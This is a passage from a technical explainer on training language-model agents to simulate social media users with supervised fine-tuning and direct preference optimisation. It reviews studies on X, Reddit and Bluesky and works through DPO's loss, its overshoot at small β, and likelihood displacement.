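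The BluePrint experiments fit the hypothesis. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, an instruction-tuned model, and tested it on five of the 25 groups. Fine-tuning raised the overlap between the 100 most characteristic words of real and generated posts from 0.010 to 0.131, where 1 would mean identical lists. It lowered the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their embeddings from 0.51 to 0.26. People picked out the generated post 56 per cent of the time for the best fine-tuned model, compared with 72 per cent for the best model without fine-tuning. Part of this drop may come from selection, because the researchers had the 7B models write three candidates and asked Qwen to pick the most human-like. The F1 score for actions rose only from 0.331 to 0.355.

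That average combines groups whose results differed widely. The action score rose from 0.528 to 0.622 among the sports fans but fell from 0.191 to 0.126 among the critics of the Supreme Court.

However, the weak result for actions may come mostly from the data rather than the balance of the loss. The "ignore" labels and the causes of follows are guesses, and a few posts by members of a group give little indication of what one of its thousands of other members will do next. The researchers also trained a version with focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts with confidence. Its action score was 0.343, slightly worse than with the ordinary loss. This is only an indirect test, because focal loss does not single out the action fields. A direct test would give the action term more weight and change nothing else.

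In FineRob, however, SFT improved decisions a great deal. Li and colleagues first gave a strong model each question with its correct answer, and had it write an explanation comparing the options with the user's past behaviour. They then fine-tuned smaller models to write such an explanation and choose an answer. The table shows Mistral 7B's F1 scores, in per cent, on the Twitter questions.

| Question | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
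|---|---|---|
| Which post did the user act on? | 20 | 64 |
| What type of action was it? | 63 | 88 |
| What did the user write? | 27 | 56 |

The chosen answer is a single letter at the end of a long explanation, so it makes up an even smaller share of the loss than the action word in the example above. A model can evidently learn to decide better despite this small share, but the explanation works towards the decision, unlike the text of an ordinary reply. Training helped less in other cases. On Reddit, the score for what the user wrote rose only from 20 to 21, which Li and colleagues attribute to short comments with few clues to the writer's character. On Twitter, GPT-4o scored 87 on the type of action without fine-tuning, so fine-tuning only brought a small model up to the level of a large one.

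Münker and colleagues used a classifier to estimate whether a user will reply and a separately fine-tuned language model to write the reply. Because the models are trained separately, the text cannot outweigh the decision during training. Neither model has to produce likes or reposts, so the study cannot show whether separating the tasks would help an agent with a full set of actions.

### Form and content in three languages

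Schwager and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how SFT changes the text itself. They study a task they call Conditioned Comment Prediction, in which a model predicts a given user's reply to a given post. They fine-tuned 8-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Ministral and tested them on 650 unseen users per language. The English and German replies come from X and mostly concern politics. Each model predicted the last recorded reply of every test user, and the researchers repeated this five times.

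With both a biography and a history in the prompt, Llama gave these results before and after fine-tuning:

| Language | BLEU | Length ratio | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.053 → 0.083 | 1.110 → 0.961 | 0.420 → 0.397 |
| German | 0.065 → 0.095 | 1.205 → 0.915 | 0.509 → 0.504 |
| Luxembourgish | 0.007 → 0.009 | 1.291 → 0.897 | 0.579 → 0.605 |

In English, the replies moved closer to the real ones in wording, length and meaning. In German, the wording improved just as much, but the distance in meaning fell by only 0.005, about as much as it varied between repeated runs. Qwen3's German replies moved slightly further from the real ones in meaning. In Luxembourgish, all three models' replies moved closer to the real ones in length but further away in meaning.

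The loss helps to explain how a model can match a user's style but get their opinions wrong. Suppose a model has learned to write "lol no way this ever gets" and then gives "cancelled" a higher probability than "built". This reverses the user's meaning, but the mistake increases only the last term of the loss. A wrong emoji in the same position could increase it just as much. Predicting the last word correctly requires inferring what the user thinks of the tram line, but the model can reduce most of the loss without doing so.

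Schwager and colleagues suspect that the models knew too little Luxembourgish, so training on comments taught them surface patterns but little understanding. Adding English and German examples to the training data did not help, as the distance for Luxembourgish was 0.606 with them and 0.605 without them. The difference between the languages may also come from the data. The Luxembourgish texts are news comments written over twelve years on a moderated site, and may be harder to predict than replies on X. The researchers warn against comparing the languages directly. Within Luxembourgish, though, the comparison before and after training uses the same test users, so harder data would explain why the distances are large but not why they grew.

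Even the English gain in meaning needs some caution. One test post reported that July was the hottest month ever recorded, and the real user replied "LOL". Before fine-tuning, Llama answered "By a landslide in the land of make believe", at a distance of 0.26 from the real reply. Afterwards it answered "LOL the Moon???", at a distance of 0.13. The earlier answer makes fun of the news, as the real user apparently did, while the later one makes little sense but contains "LOL". Some of the measured gain in meaning may therefore be a gain in form. The small variation between runs does not settle this or show how much the result would change with a different 650 people.

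Model size mattered less than one might expect. In English, a fine-tuned Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights came about as close in meaning (0.420) as the prompted version with 8 billion (0.418). Fine-tuning also brought the three 8-billion-weight models to almost the same BLEU score, between 0.081 and 0.083.

### Why the biography stopped mattering

Schwager and colleagues also varied the contents of the prompt. Some prompts included a biography, which a much larger Qwen3 model wrote from the user's history, describing the person's background, language, opinions and online behaviour. The table gives Llama's embedding distances for English.

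| Information about the user | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| Biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| History | 0.428 | 0.399 |
| Biography and history | 0.420 | 0.397 |

Before fine-tuning, the biography brought the replies closer in meaning but made them almost five times as long as the real ones. A description of a sarcastic conservative specifies what kind of person to imitate but doesn't show what that person's replies look like. A history contains examples of those replies, and the length of the prompted model's replies stabilised once the prompt included about five examples.

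After fine-tuning, the model has already learned the usual form of a reply, so the prompt only has to supply information about the person. A history does this almost as well alone as with a biography (0.399 against 0.397), though adding the biography raised BLEU slightly, from 0.077 to 0.083. Schwager and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned model infers the persona from the history. The experiment was also unlikely to show a large benefit from the biography, which summarised the same replies and could add no new facts. A profile with independent information, such as the user's age or survey answers, might still help.

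In the table, a fine-tuned model given no information about the user came within 0.021 of the best result in meaning. Its BLEU score was 0.076, nearly as high as the 0.083 it reached with a biography and a history. SFT therefore mostly taught Llama how people on X reply to posts of a given kind, and taught it only a little about using evidence about one person. This may be enough to simulate average reactions, but a simulation in which particular people influence one another also needs individual differences.

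Li and colleagues found that their model relied on history in a similar way. When they removed the user's past actions from the prompt, the fine-tuned Mistral's score for the type of action on Twitter fell from 88 to 43, and its score for the target fell from 64 to 40. Removing the username and self-description barely affected either score, but lowered the score for what the user wrote from 56 to 46. The researchers had trained this model to base its explanations on past behaviour, so removing the history at test time probably exaggerates the history's importance. A model trained without a history might have learned to use the profile better.

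As Li and colleagues supplied more user history, scores peaked at around 30 past actions and then declined, perhaps because older actions distracted the model. Schwager and colleagues saw no levelling off, but they never supplied more than 29 exchanges, so the two findings are compatible.

### Two further studies of X

The earlier study by Münker and colleagues found larger gains from SFT and a larger gap between English and German. They compared a prompted 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 with a fine-tuned version of the same model. For English replies, BLEU rose from 0.019 to 0.239, and the share of generated words that also occurred in the real reply rose from 0.167 to 0.387. The generated replies also matched the real ones more closely in sentiment and topic, which the researchers labelled with classifiers. The correlation between the labels of generated and real replies rose from 0.39 to 0.59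 for sentiment and from 0.34 to 0.54 for topic.

For German replies, BLEU rose only from 0.005 to 0.021 and varied widely between samples. The replies were twice as long as the real ones before fine-tuning and about a fifth too short afterwards. The correlation for topic stayed close to zero, though the researchers consider these classifiers unreliable in German. They attribute the gap between English and German to the smaller amount of German text in the language model's pretraining. The platform records may also have contributed, because the researchers had 17.8 million English replies before filtering and only 185,000 German ones, which gave them far more choice of very active users in English.

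They also trained the model to write politicians' posts from a name, a party and a topic. The German results were somewhat better than those for replies. Fine-tuning made the generated posts almost exactly as long as the real ones and clearly closer to them in an embedding space. The prompt includes the party and topic, which mostly determine what a politician posts, but it omits much of what shapes a private person's reply. Based on these results, the researchers recommend running a simulation only in the setting in which its agents were trained and tested.

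In *Next Reply Prediction*, Münker and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned replies resemble human replies in aggregate as well as individually. They had Qwen3 8B answer 1,000 test cases per language before and after fine-tuning. They averaged various features over the human replies and over each set of model replies, then scored how similar the averages were. A score of 1 means the features are in exactly the same proportions. Fine-tuning brought the replies closer to the human ones on every set of features. In English, similarity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 for style and readability and from 0.94 to 0.98 for grammar. In German, the gain in style was small (0.79 to 0.80), but similarity in how replies spread over clusters of related texts rose from 0.80 to 0.97.

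The prompted model wrote more complex sentences, used more conjunctions and expressed more positive emotion than the real users. Fine-tuning reduced these tendencies. The figures are averages, so they are evidence of the text's form and general mix of subjects, but they don't show that the model predicted any individual's opinion.

The fine-tuned replies also remained distinguishable from human ones. The best German classifier reached an F1 score of 0.83 on prompted replies and 0.69 on fine-tuned ones. Random guessing among human, prompted and fine-tuned text would score about 0.33. In English, a classifier based only on the frequencies of individual words scored 0.78 on prompted replies and 0.50 on fine-tuned ones. SFT had evidently removed many of the words typical of an assistant, and the better classifiers had to rely on subtler differences.

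Schwager and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to the loss, which encourages a model to match the surface of a text more than its meaning. They propose training objectives that directly penalise differences in meaning, and name direct preference optimisation as a candidate.

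## How does direct preference optimisation use real behaviour as a preference?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model only on what users did. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains it away from a rejected response. For the tram announcement, the chosen response might be the real user's "lol no way this ever gets built", and the rejected one a model's "What an exciting step for our city!" Whether this teaches an agent meaning as well as form depends largely on where the rejected responses come from and how far training pushes them apart from the chosen ones.

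Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed the method for assistants, using people's judgements of which of two answers was better. They wanted to select the best of the many behaviours a model learns from human text, rather than reproduce each as often as people do. In one of their examples, an assistant should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. A simulated population, however, should repeat it about as often as real people do.

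### From a reward to a loss

Before DPO, developers usually turned people's judgements into training in two steps. They first trained a reward model, which gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), so that its scores agreed with people's choices. They then used reinforcement learning to make the assistant produce high-scoring responses. An assistant trained for the score alone may settle on a few high-scoring answers, or drift towards text for which the scores mean little. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving a reference model, and maximise

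average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π stands for the probabilities of the model in training and π_ref for those of the reference model, usually the model saved after SFT. KL is the divergence used earlier to compare populations, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises differences between them.

This problem has an exact solution:

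π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The best model starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A small β lets small differences in reward cause large changes in behaviour. For example, if one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another, its odds against the other are multiplied by 2.7 when β is 0.1, but only by 1.1 when β is 1.

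Nobody can compute Z(x) for text, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

They combined this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for choices between two options. It gives the probability that response 1 beats response 2 as

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

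Equal rewards give each response a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of 1 gives the better one 73 per cent. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Since Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, it cancels. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is then

L = −log σ(β · [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))])

The two logarithms inside the brackets are called log-ratios. Each measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. Developers can reduce this loss directly, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

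When training starts, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-ratio of the tram user's reply to 0.5 and lowers that of the model-written reply to −1.0. The real reply is now 1.65 times as likely as before, and the model-written reply is 0.37 times as likely. The gap between the log-ratios is 1.5. Multiplying it by a β of 0.1 gives 0.15, and σ(0.15) is 0.537, so the loss is −log 0.537, or 0.62.

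The probabilities have changed a lot, but the loss has hardly fallen. Training gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly or with little confidence. This pair's weight has only dropped from 0.50 to 0.46, so training still pushes the two responses apart almost as hard as at first. With a β of 1, the same log-ratios would give a loss of 0.20 and a weight of 0.18.

For the formula to give the real reply a 90 per cent chance of being preferred, its probability relative to the other reply must grow ninefold when β is 1, but about 3.5 billion times when β is 0.1. A long reply can reach that larger factor if its relative probability doubles at each of about 32 tokens, but if the reply is a single action word, the whole increase must come from that word.

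### Nobody stated a preference

In the original method, people read two answers and say which they prefer. Gao and colleagues' annotators did something similar for the steps of an agent's reasoning. But the record of the tram user contains only what the user did. The user never saw the model-written reply, and might have agreed with it or posted something like it on another day.

Such a pair therefore teaches the model to tell recorded responses from generated ones. The "reward" it learns measures how much more typical a response is of the records than of the source of the rejected responses. The classifiers that measure detectability have a similar task and the same weakness. If the generated responses are longer or more formal than the real ones, a model can separate the two by length or tone without learning anything about the user's opinions.

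Huang and colleagues use the simplest design. The prompt contains a topic and a user profile, and the chosen response is always the real user's recorded action with its text. For the rejected responses, they sample several candidates for the same prompt from the model before any training on platform records. They keep three that differ from the real response in action or are far from it in meaning. The reference model is the one saved after supervised fine-tuning.

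These rejected responses show the model how the platform's users differ from an ordinary assistant. SFT has already taught it much of this, so it may now be unlikely to write many of the rejected responses. Rafailov and colleagues preferred to sample both answers from the reference model. If that model was not available, they first trained a reference on the chosen answers, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the source of the data.

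The filter also removes some of the most useful pairs. It would probably discard "lol no way this ever gets cancelled", because that reply takes the same action as the real tram reply and has a similar embedding. Yet the pair would isolate the user's opinion, because the replies differ only in the opinion they express.

In Zhang and colleagues' method, each response is a "trajectory" that contains reasoning about the user's profile and past behaviour, followed by a choice of post or comment, an action and, if needed, a text. The platform records contain no such reasoning, so a teacher model that has been told what the user did writes a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues use these explanations for SFT. For DPO, they compare a trajectory generated by the SFT model with a reference trajectory, which combines the real behaviour with an explanation of this kind.

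An LLM judge decides which of the two is the chosen response. It knows whether the user commented, liked or reposted, but it doesn't see the real comment, so it can't reward a trajectory for repeating the user's words. It gives each trajectory 1 to 5 points on ten criteria:

- the right type of action
- a suitable level of engagement
- attention to the thread
- consistency with the user's profile
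- sensible use of the user's past comments
- consistency of stance
- naturalness
- specificity
- valid format
- plausible reasoning

The researchers made this list by having a judge write free-form criticisms of simulated behaviour, which a language model then condensed into ten criteria. Human annotators checked that the criteria covered the faults without repetition.

The score is the sum of the ten ratings, with the rating for the type of action counted twice, divided by 11. The researchers drop a pair if the judge is unsure, the scores are close, the trajectories are nearly the same, or the winner won mainly because of its length. They also drop pairs with an invalid format or with invented claims about the user's psychology.

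Zhang and colleagues write that the double weight keeps surface fluency from outweighing the action, but it doesn't guarantee this. A trajectory with the right action that gets 5 for it and 3 on everything else scores 3.36, while one with the wrong action that gets 1 for it and 5 on everything else scores 4.27. If the reference trajectory, which always contains the user's real action, scored lower in this way, DPO would train the model away from what the user did.

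The criteria can also count against real comments. Specificity rewards replies that address details of the thread and penalises vague ones, but people often write "LOL" or "this". A judge may therefore prefer the SFT model's more detailed comment to the real one, and the model's comment then becomes the chosen response. The preference thus depends partly on how the judge assesses faithfulness. However, the judge can identify mistakes that the SFT model still makes, including poor use of the user's history, whereas Huang and colleagues' pairs mostly contain mistakes made by the untrained model.

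In both designs, as in SFT, a long text or explanation can contribute more than the action, because the log-ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. DPO concentrates on the decision only when the two responses differ in little else, for example when the user liked a post and the model would have reposted it without comment.

### Where would ideal training end?

The formulas above also show what DPO would do to the frequencies of actions if training ran to its ideal end. Suppose that in a given situation real users choose response y with probability p(y), and that the rejected responses come from a distribution q(y). Take two responses, A and B. Pairs in which A is chosen and B rejected occur with probability p(A)·q(B), and the reverse with probability p(B)·q(A). Among all pairs of A and B, A therefore wins in a share of

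p(A)·q(B) / (p(A)·q(B) + p(B)·q(A))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward of log(p/q). Ideal training makes the reward implied by the model equal to it, up to a constant that is the same for all responses, so that β · log(π / π_ref) = log(p / q) + constant. Solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (p(y) / q(y))^(1/β)

The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side must still be rescaled to add up to 1. With a β of 0.1, the exponent is 10. In the next table, the reference model and the source of the rejected responses have the same probabilities. All figures are percentages.

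| Action | Reference and rejected | Real users | Ideal result, β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 50 | 60 | 91 | 67 | 60 | 52 |
| Reply | 30 | 30 | 9 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Repost | 20 | 10 | 0.006 | 5 | 10 | 18 |

With a β of 1, the model reproduces the behaviour of real users exactly. With a β of 0.1, which Huang and colleagues use, it likes 91 per cent of posts instead of 60 and almost never reposts. A β above 1 keeps the model too close to its starting behaviour.

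The pairs of a like and a reply show why the model overshoots. The like wins 54.5 per cent of them, because real users like posts slightly more often than the reference model does. To match that small lead with a β of 0.1, the model has to raise the odds of a like against a reply more than sixfold, from 5:3 to about 10:1. Among real users the odds are 2:1. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the same mechanism in general terms: DPO makes a response more likely as long as its true chance of winning exceeds the chance that the model implies. When β is small, the implied chance changes little even when the model's behaviour changes a lot.

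Habits of style would grow in the same way. Suppose that users write "lol" in 12 per cent of replies and the reference model does so in 10 per cent, and that they differ in nothing else. With a β of 0.1, the ideal trained model would write "lol" in 46 per cent of replies, greatly exaggerating the users' habit.

Action accuracy would not reveal the problem. An agent that takes each action exactly as often as real users do, 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, picks the recorded action in 46 per cent of cases when nothing else about the case helps to predict it. The overshooting agent is right in 57 per cent of cases, because it nearly always picks the most common action. A population of such agents would still make a poor test of a feed algorithm, since hardly any post would spread through reposts. An evaluation therefore also has to compare how often simulated and real users take each action.

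SFT has no such exponent. If it worked perfectly, it would reproduce the distribution of real users, and DPO could only preserve that result or make it worse. The case for adding DPO is that SFT falls short in practice, because data is limited and the loss rewards form more than meaning.

If the SFT model already matches the real users, the source of the rejected responses determines whether DPO would preserve that match. If the SFT model itself writes them, p and q are equal, their ratio is 1, and the model stays the same for any β. If they come from the untrained model, as in Huang and colleagues' design, the ratio is not 1. For example, if the SFT model matches the real users in the table and the rejected responses follow the first column, a β of 0.1 would raise the share of likes from the correct 60 per cent to 93 per cent. Even a β of 1 would raise it to 67 per cent.

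### Why real training stops short of the ideal

The 91 per cent is a calculated figure, and several features of real training change it. Huang and colleagues train with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the rate they use for SFT, for up to ten epochs (passes through the data). Small steps and early stopping leave a model somewhere between the reference and the ideal result. On the way, the model may pass close to the real distribution, so the best stopping point can come well before the loss stops falling.

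The records also rarely contain the same situation twice, so a flexible model can memorise which response won each pair instead of learning how often each action wins. The loss then has no minimum, because it keeps falling towards zero as the gap between the log-ratios grows. Only stopping training limits how far the model moves.

Filtering the rejected responses can also change the end point of training. Huang and colleagues' filter removes a candidate that is identical to the user's response, for example when both are a bare like. Dropping these pairs makes no difference, because identical responses cancel in the loss. But if the researchers keep sampling until every record has three rejected responses that differ from the user's, common actions appear as the preferred response too often. Suppose users choose three actions 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time, and a model that already matches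 these shares generates its own rejected responses. With a β of 0.1, this procedure would in theory raise the model's most common action from 50 to about 98 per cent.

The formula applies only loosely to Zhang and colleagues' design, because a judge selects the chosen responses and some of them come from the model. The result of training therefore depends on the judge's choices as well as on the users' behaviour.

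### Self-play

Treating real text as chosen and a model's own text as rejected predates its use for simulated users. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version called SPIN. An SFT model answers the prompts in its training data, and the next model learns to prefer the original responses over these answers. That model then writes the answers for the following round and becomes the new reference model. The researchers describe this as a game in which each version tries to distinguish the target text from its predecessor's text. They distinguish SPIN from DPO because it needs no preference data and runs in rounds, but with the usual loss function, the formula for each round is nearly the same as DPO's.

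Chen and colleagues prove the overshoot formula for the case where the reference model writes the rejected responses. They express the exponent as 1/λ, where λ plays the role of β. They also prove that training stops changing a model once it matches the target distribution, and they conclude that training converges to that distribution.

Their formula does not support this conclusion for every λ. Each full round multiplies the logarithmic gap between the model and the target by 1 − 1/λ. A λ of 1 closes the gap in one round, and a λ of 5 leaves 80 per cent of it. With a λ of 0.1, the factor is −9, so each round would overshoot the target and leave a gap nine times as large in the opposite direction. In the example above, the first round almost eliminates reposts, and a second full round would make the agent repost nearly every time. Ideal rounds settle on the real distribution only if λ is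 above 0.5.

In practice, Chen and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 with small learning rates and two epochs per round, then raised λ to 5 in the last round, when the model was close to convergence. The model's average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 58.1 to 60.8 after the first round and to 63.2 after the fourth. Another epoch of SFT on the same kind of data instead lowered it to 57.2. Evidently, training that stops well short of the ideal can help even when the formula predicts an extreme swing. But the scores measure the quality of an assistant, and the "human" responses used as targets came from dialogues generated by OpenAI's models, so the experiment is weak evidence that SPIN would reproduce people's behaviour.

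In later experiments, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025, *SPACE*) found that SPIN's average score peaked at the second round and then declined. They argue that once the generated responses equal the real ones, the loss is constant and any model counts as optimal. This is true for a single pair of identical responses. But when only the distributions match, most pairs still contain two different texts, and Chen and colleagues' proof implies that the average loss is lowest if the model doesn't change. The usable signal does become weak compared with the noise of individual pairs, which may be enough to explain the decline. Instead of comparing the two responses, *SPACE* classifies each one separately as real or generated, and its ideal end point is the real distribution, with no exponent.

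Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, report a further problem with SPIN. Over several rounds, the target responses had higher rewards than the generated ones, but the model was less likely to write them. This is possible because the reward measures only how far a response's probability has moved from its value under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the tram user's reply a probability of one in a million and its own most likely reply one in a thousand. If training doubles the first probability and halves the second, the loss falls, but the model is still 250 times as likely to write its own reply.

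### When both responses become less likely

DPO can even make the real response less likely than it was before training, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. In the worked example, log-ratios of +0.5 and −1.0 gave a loss of 0.62. Log-ratios of −3.0 and −4.5 have the same gap and give the same loss, although the user's actual reply has become 20 times less likely.

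*Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the logarithm, which lets the rejected response dominate training. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.5, that probability can at most double, but the rejected response's probability can keep halving, and each halving widens the gap between their log-probabilities as much as doubling the chosen response's probability would. When both responses become less likely, the lost probability goes to responses outside the training pairs. For a simulated user, these could be replies that neither a real user nor an earlier version of the model wrote.

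In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect develops. They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on pairs of better and worse summaries of Reddit posts, using low-rank adapters and a β of 0.01. Of the chosen summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6 per cent kept becoming less likely in each of the next three. GPT-4 judged the trained model's summaries better than those of the model before training in 51.8 per cent of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0 per cent after two and 34.7 per cent after four.

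These results strongly support checking a model after every epoch instead of training until the loss stops falling. They do not show that four epochs would ruin a simulated user, since the task was summarising and β was a tenth of the value Huang and colleagues used. Pipano and colleagues also tested a modified loss that penalises a chosen response more strongly as it becomes less likely. The win rate with this loss stayed near 51 per cent throughout, so most of the decline came from DPO's loss rather than from repeating the data.

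Pipano and colleagues also cast doubt on the penalty that is supposed to keep the model close to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues value this penalty partly because it preserves variety and stops the model from settling on a single high-reward answer. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss is equally consistent with a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the training pairs. Under that objective, if some response outside the pairs has a reward at least as high as those in the pairs, the ideal model makes the responses in the pairs at most 37 per cent as likely as before. The loss alone therefore does not guarantee that the rest of the model's behaviour stays near the reference.

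Models that simulate users have to reproduce the variety in users' behaviour. The overshoot calculation predicts that actions will become less varied even without displacement, as reposts disappear and likes predominate. Displacement also risks spreading the model's probability over text from outside the records, which may look varied without resembling what users write.

According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), displacement arises when the chosen and rejected responses are similar in meaning, because the model assigns them similar probabilities and tends to lower both while widening the gap. This supports Huang and colleagues' filter, which removes candidates close to the real reply. It also means the "built" and "cancelled" replies would be a difficult pair to learn from, since training that makes the rejected reply less likely may also make the real user's reply less likely.

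## Do the two stages together bring agents closer to real users?

In theory, direct preference optimisation (DPO) after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could correct an agent's remaining mistakes, but it could also exaggerate users' habits or make their real replies less likely. Huang et al. and Zhang et al. each trained agents on social media records in two stages and compared them with agents that had only part of the training. In both experiments, SFT on the recorded responses alone improved the agents' text but not their choice of action, and agents trained in both stages chose actions best. Neither experiment shows that the preference pairs themselves caused the improvement.

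### An experiment with 924 users of X

Huang and colleagues took their records from TwiBot-20, a bot-detection research dataset of 33.5 million tweets from 229,000 accounts. They removed the bots and kept users in the "politics" category who had both tweets and follow links, which left 924 users and 20,061 tweets. A language model read each user's account details and tweets and wrote a profile of the user's likely identity, interests, posting style and ways of interacting. The agent was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 3 billion weights.

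The researchers scored the text with BERTScore. This metric matches each token in one text with the token in the other that has the most similar embedding, then averages the similarities in both directions. A language model also judged whether each agent was suitable as a simulated user. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Agent | Action accuracy | BERTScore | Judged suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
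| Random | 36.11 | 28.55 | 2.11 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 60.56 | 48.26 | 52.41 |
| SFT only | 54.44 | 52.66 | 44.83 |
| DPO only | 53.89 | 47.95 | 61.27 |
| SFT, then DPO | 65.56 | 58.05 | 59.44 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 52.36 | 46.32 | 71.85 |

SFT alone brought the text closer to what users had written, but lowered action accuracy by 6 points. DPO alone lowered action accuracy by almost 7 points and hardly changed the text score. The agent trained with both stages had the best scores, 5 points above the untrained model for actions and 10 points above it for text.

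Huang and colleagues conclude that an agent needs SFT before DPO can work well. *Shop-R1* (2025), a study of simulated online shoppers, gives a more extreme example, in which a model trained only with rewards, without SFT, predicted the exact action in just 4.63 per cent of cases. The comparison is loose because reward training can only reinforce responses that the model already produces now and then, whereas in DPO the platform records supply the chosen responses.

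### How reliable is the 5-point gain?

The standard deviations for action accuracy are large, from about 20 to 27 points for the Qwen agents in the table. Huang and colleagues describe the scores as averages over five runs. If whole runs varied this much, a difference of 5 points could easily be due to chance. But we would also expect accuracy to vary this much between groups of about three to six decisions, so the deviations may describe individual users or small batches.

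The test was probably small, judging by the scores. All but one of the action accuracies are multiples of 1/180, allowing for rounding. For example, 60.56 per cent is 109 out of 180 and 65.56 per cent is 118 out of 180, so the whole gain over the untrained model may come from nine decisions. If each agent made 180 separate decisions, two equally good agents could easily differ by 5 points. The 11-point difference between SFT alone and both stages is harder to attribute to chance. Both differences are less certain, though, if the five runs repeated the same 36 cases.

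The untrained model's score may also have been partly luck. The four other untrained models, including a larger Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, scored only 48 to 52 per cent on actions. Huang and colleagues write that they chose the 3-billion-weight model for its strong ability in social interaction. If they based that choice on these scores, chance probably raised the model's score. In that case, SFT may not have harmed the choice of action at all, and the true gain from the two stages may be larger than 5 points.

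DPO may also have taught the agent to favour the most common action. With a β of 0.1, the value used here, this can raise accuracy while making the mix of actions less realistic, as the overshoot calculation showed. The random agent was right 36 per cent of the time, which suggests that the test involved about three actions, although the simulator offers eight. An agent that guesses evenly among three actions is right a third of the time, whatever real users prefer. Huang and colleagues don't report how often users and agents took each action, or how well an agent would score by always choosing the most common one.

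The paper also does not state that any users or period were kept out of training for the test. If the test included tweets from the training data, the trained agents could have memorised some of them. This could have inflated the text scores, though it would not explain why SFT lowered action accuracy. The profiles are another possible leak, because the model that wrote them read the users' tweets, perhaps including those the agent later had to predict. The agent relied heavily on these profiles. Without them, its action accuracy was 58.33 per cent and its BERTScore was 45.16, which is below the score of the untrained model with profiles.

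The suitability scores are almost certainly percentages of agents that the judge approved, although Huang and colleagues describe suitability as a continuous score from 0 to 100. They prompt the judge to answer yes or no, and the standard deviations they report match those of yes-or-no answers. For example, if 71.85 per cent of answers are yes, the standard deviation is √(0.7185 × 0.2815), or 0.45, which is the reported value.

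The judge gave this approval to untrained Llama more often than to the fully trained agent, 72 per cent of the time against 59. Huang and colleagues suggest that Llama's earlier training favours socially appropriate responses. This points to a weakness in the measure, since real political users are often not socially appropriate. SFT alone also brought the text closer to real tweets but made approval less likely. The trained agent did not have the highest score on either of the judge's two other ratings, although Huang and colleagues describe its scores as superior. The untrained 7-billion-weight Qwen scored higher on engagement (3.29 against 3.20), and Llama on robustness across social contexts (3.51 against 2.73).

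Their further experiments, on Weibo and with whole simulated populations, do not test SFT and DPO separately.

### Teaching an agent to explain what users did

Zhang and colleagues worked with far more data. Their dataset, from October 2026, contains 5.57 million actions by 5,862 users of Reddit, Bluesky and Twitter, about 950 each. They also kept their test users separate, training on 5,000 users and reserving the other 862 for validation and testing. Every profile and remembered action predates the action the agent has to predict. The dataset favours accounts with long histories, so the results are weak evidence about people who seldom post.

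The agent receives a profile with 41 descriptors, which a language model inferred from the user's history. Twenty-two describe general traits, such as personality, values and moral concerns. The other 19 describe online behaviour, such as expressiveness, influence over others and the tendency to repost. The agent also receives five of the user's earlier actions. The researchers select these with BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the current thread and gives rare words more weight. Before choosing an action, the agent picks the post or one of its comments as the target.

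Zhang and colleagues use SFT explanations written by a teacher model that had already been shown what the user did. Each explanation has two parts, identity activation and action decision. For the user who answered the tram announcement with "lol no way this ever gets built", identity activation might cover a general distrust of officials and an old comment about a bridge that opened four years late. Action decision might then cover why the announcement itself, rather than another comment, would provoke this user, and why a short dismissive comment would be more natural than a like.

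A language model checked whether each explanation fitted the profile, the remembered actions and the thread, and whether both of its parts were coherent. The researchers discarded any explanation that failed a check. In the test, the agent had to write its own explanation without knowing what the user did.

This makes the agent's task harder than the teacher's. The teacher is given the outcome and can look for the one old comment that fits it, while the agent has to decide which of five old comments matters without being given the outcome. So Zhang and colleagues treat the explanations as useful training material, not as a record of what users were thinking.

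### What each stage added

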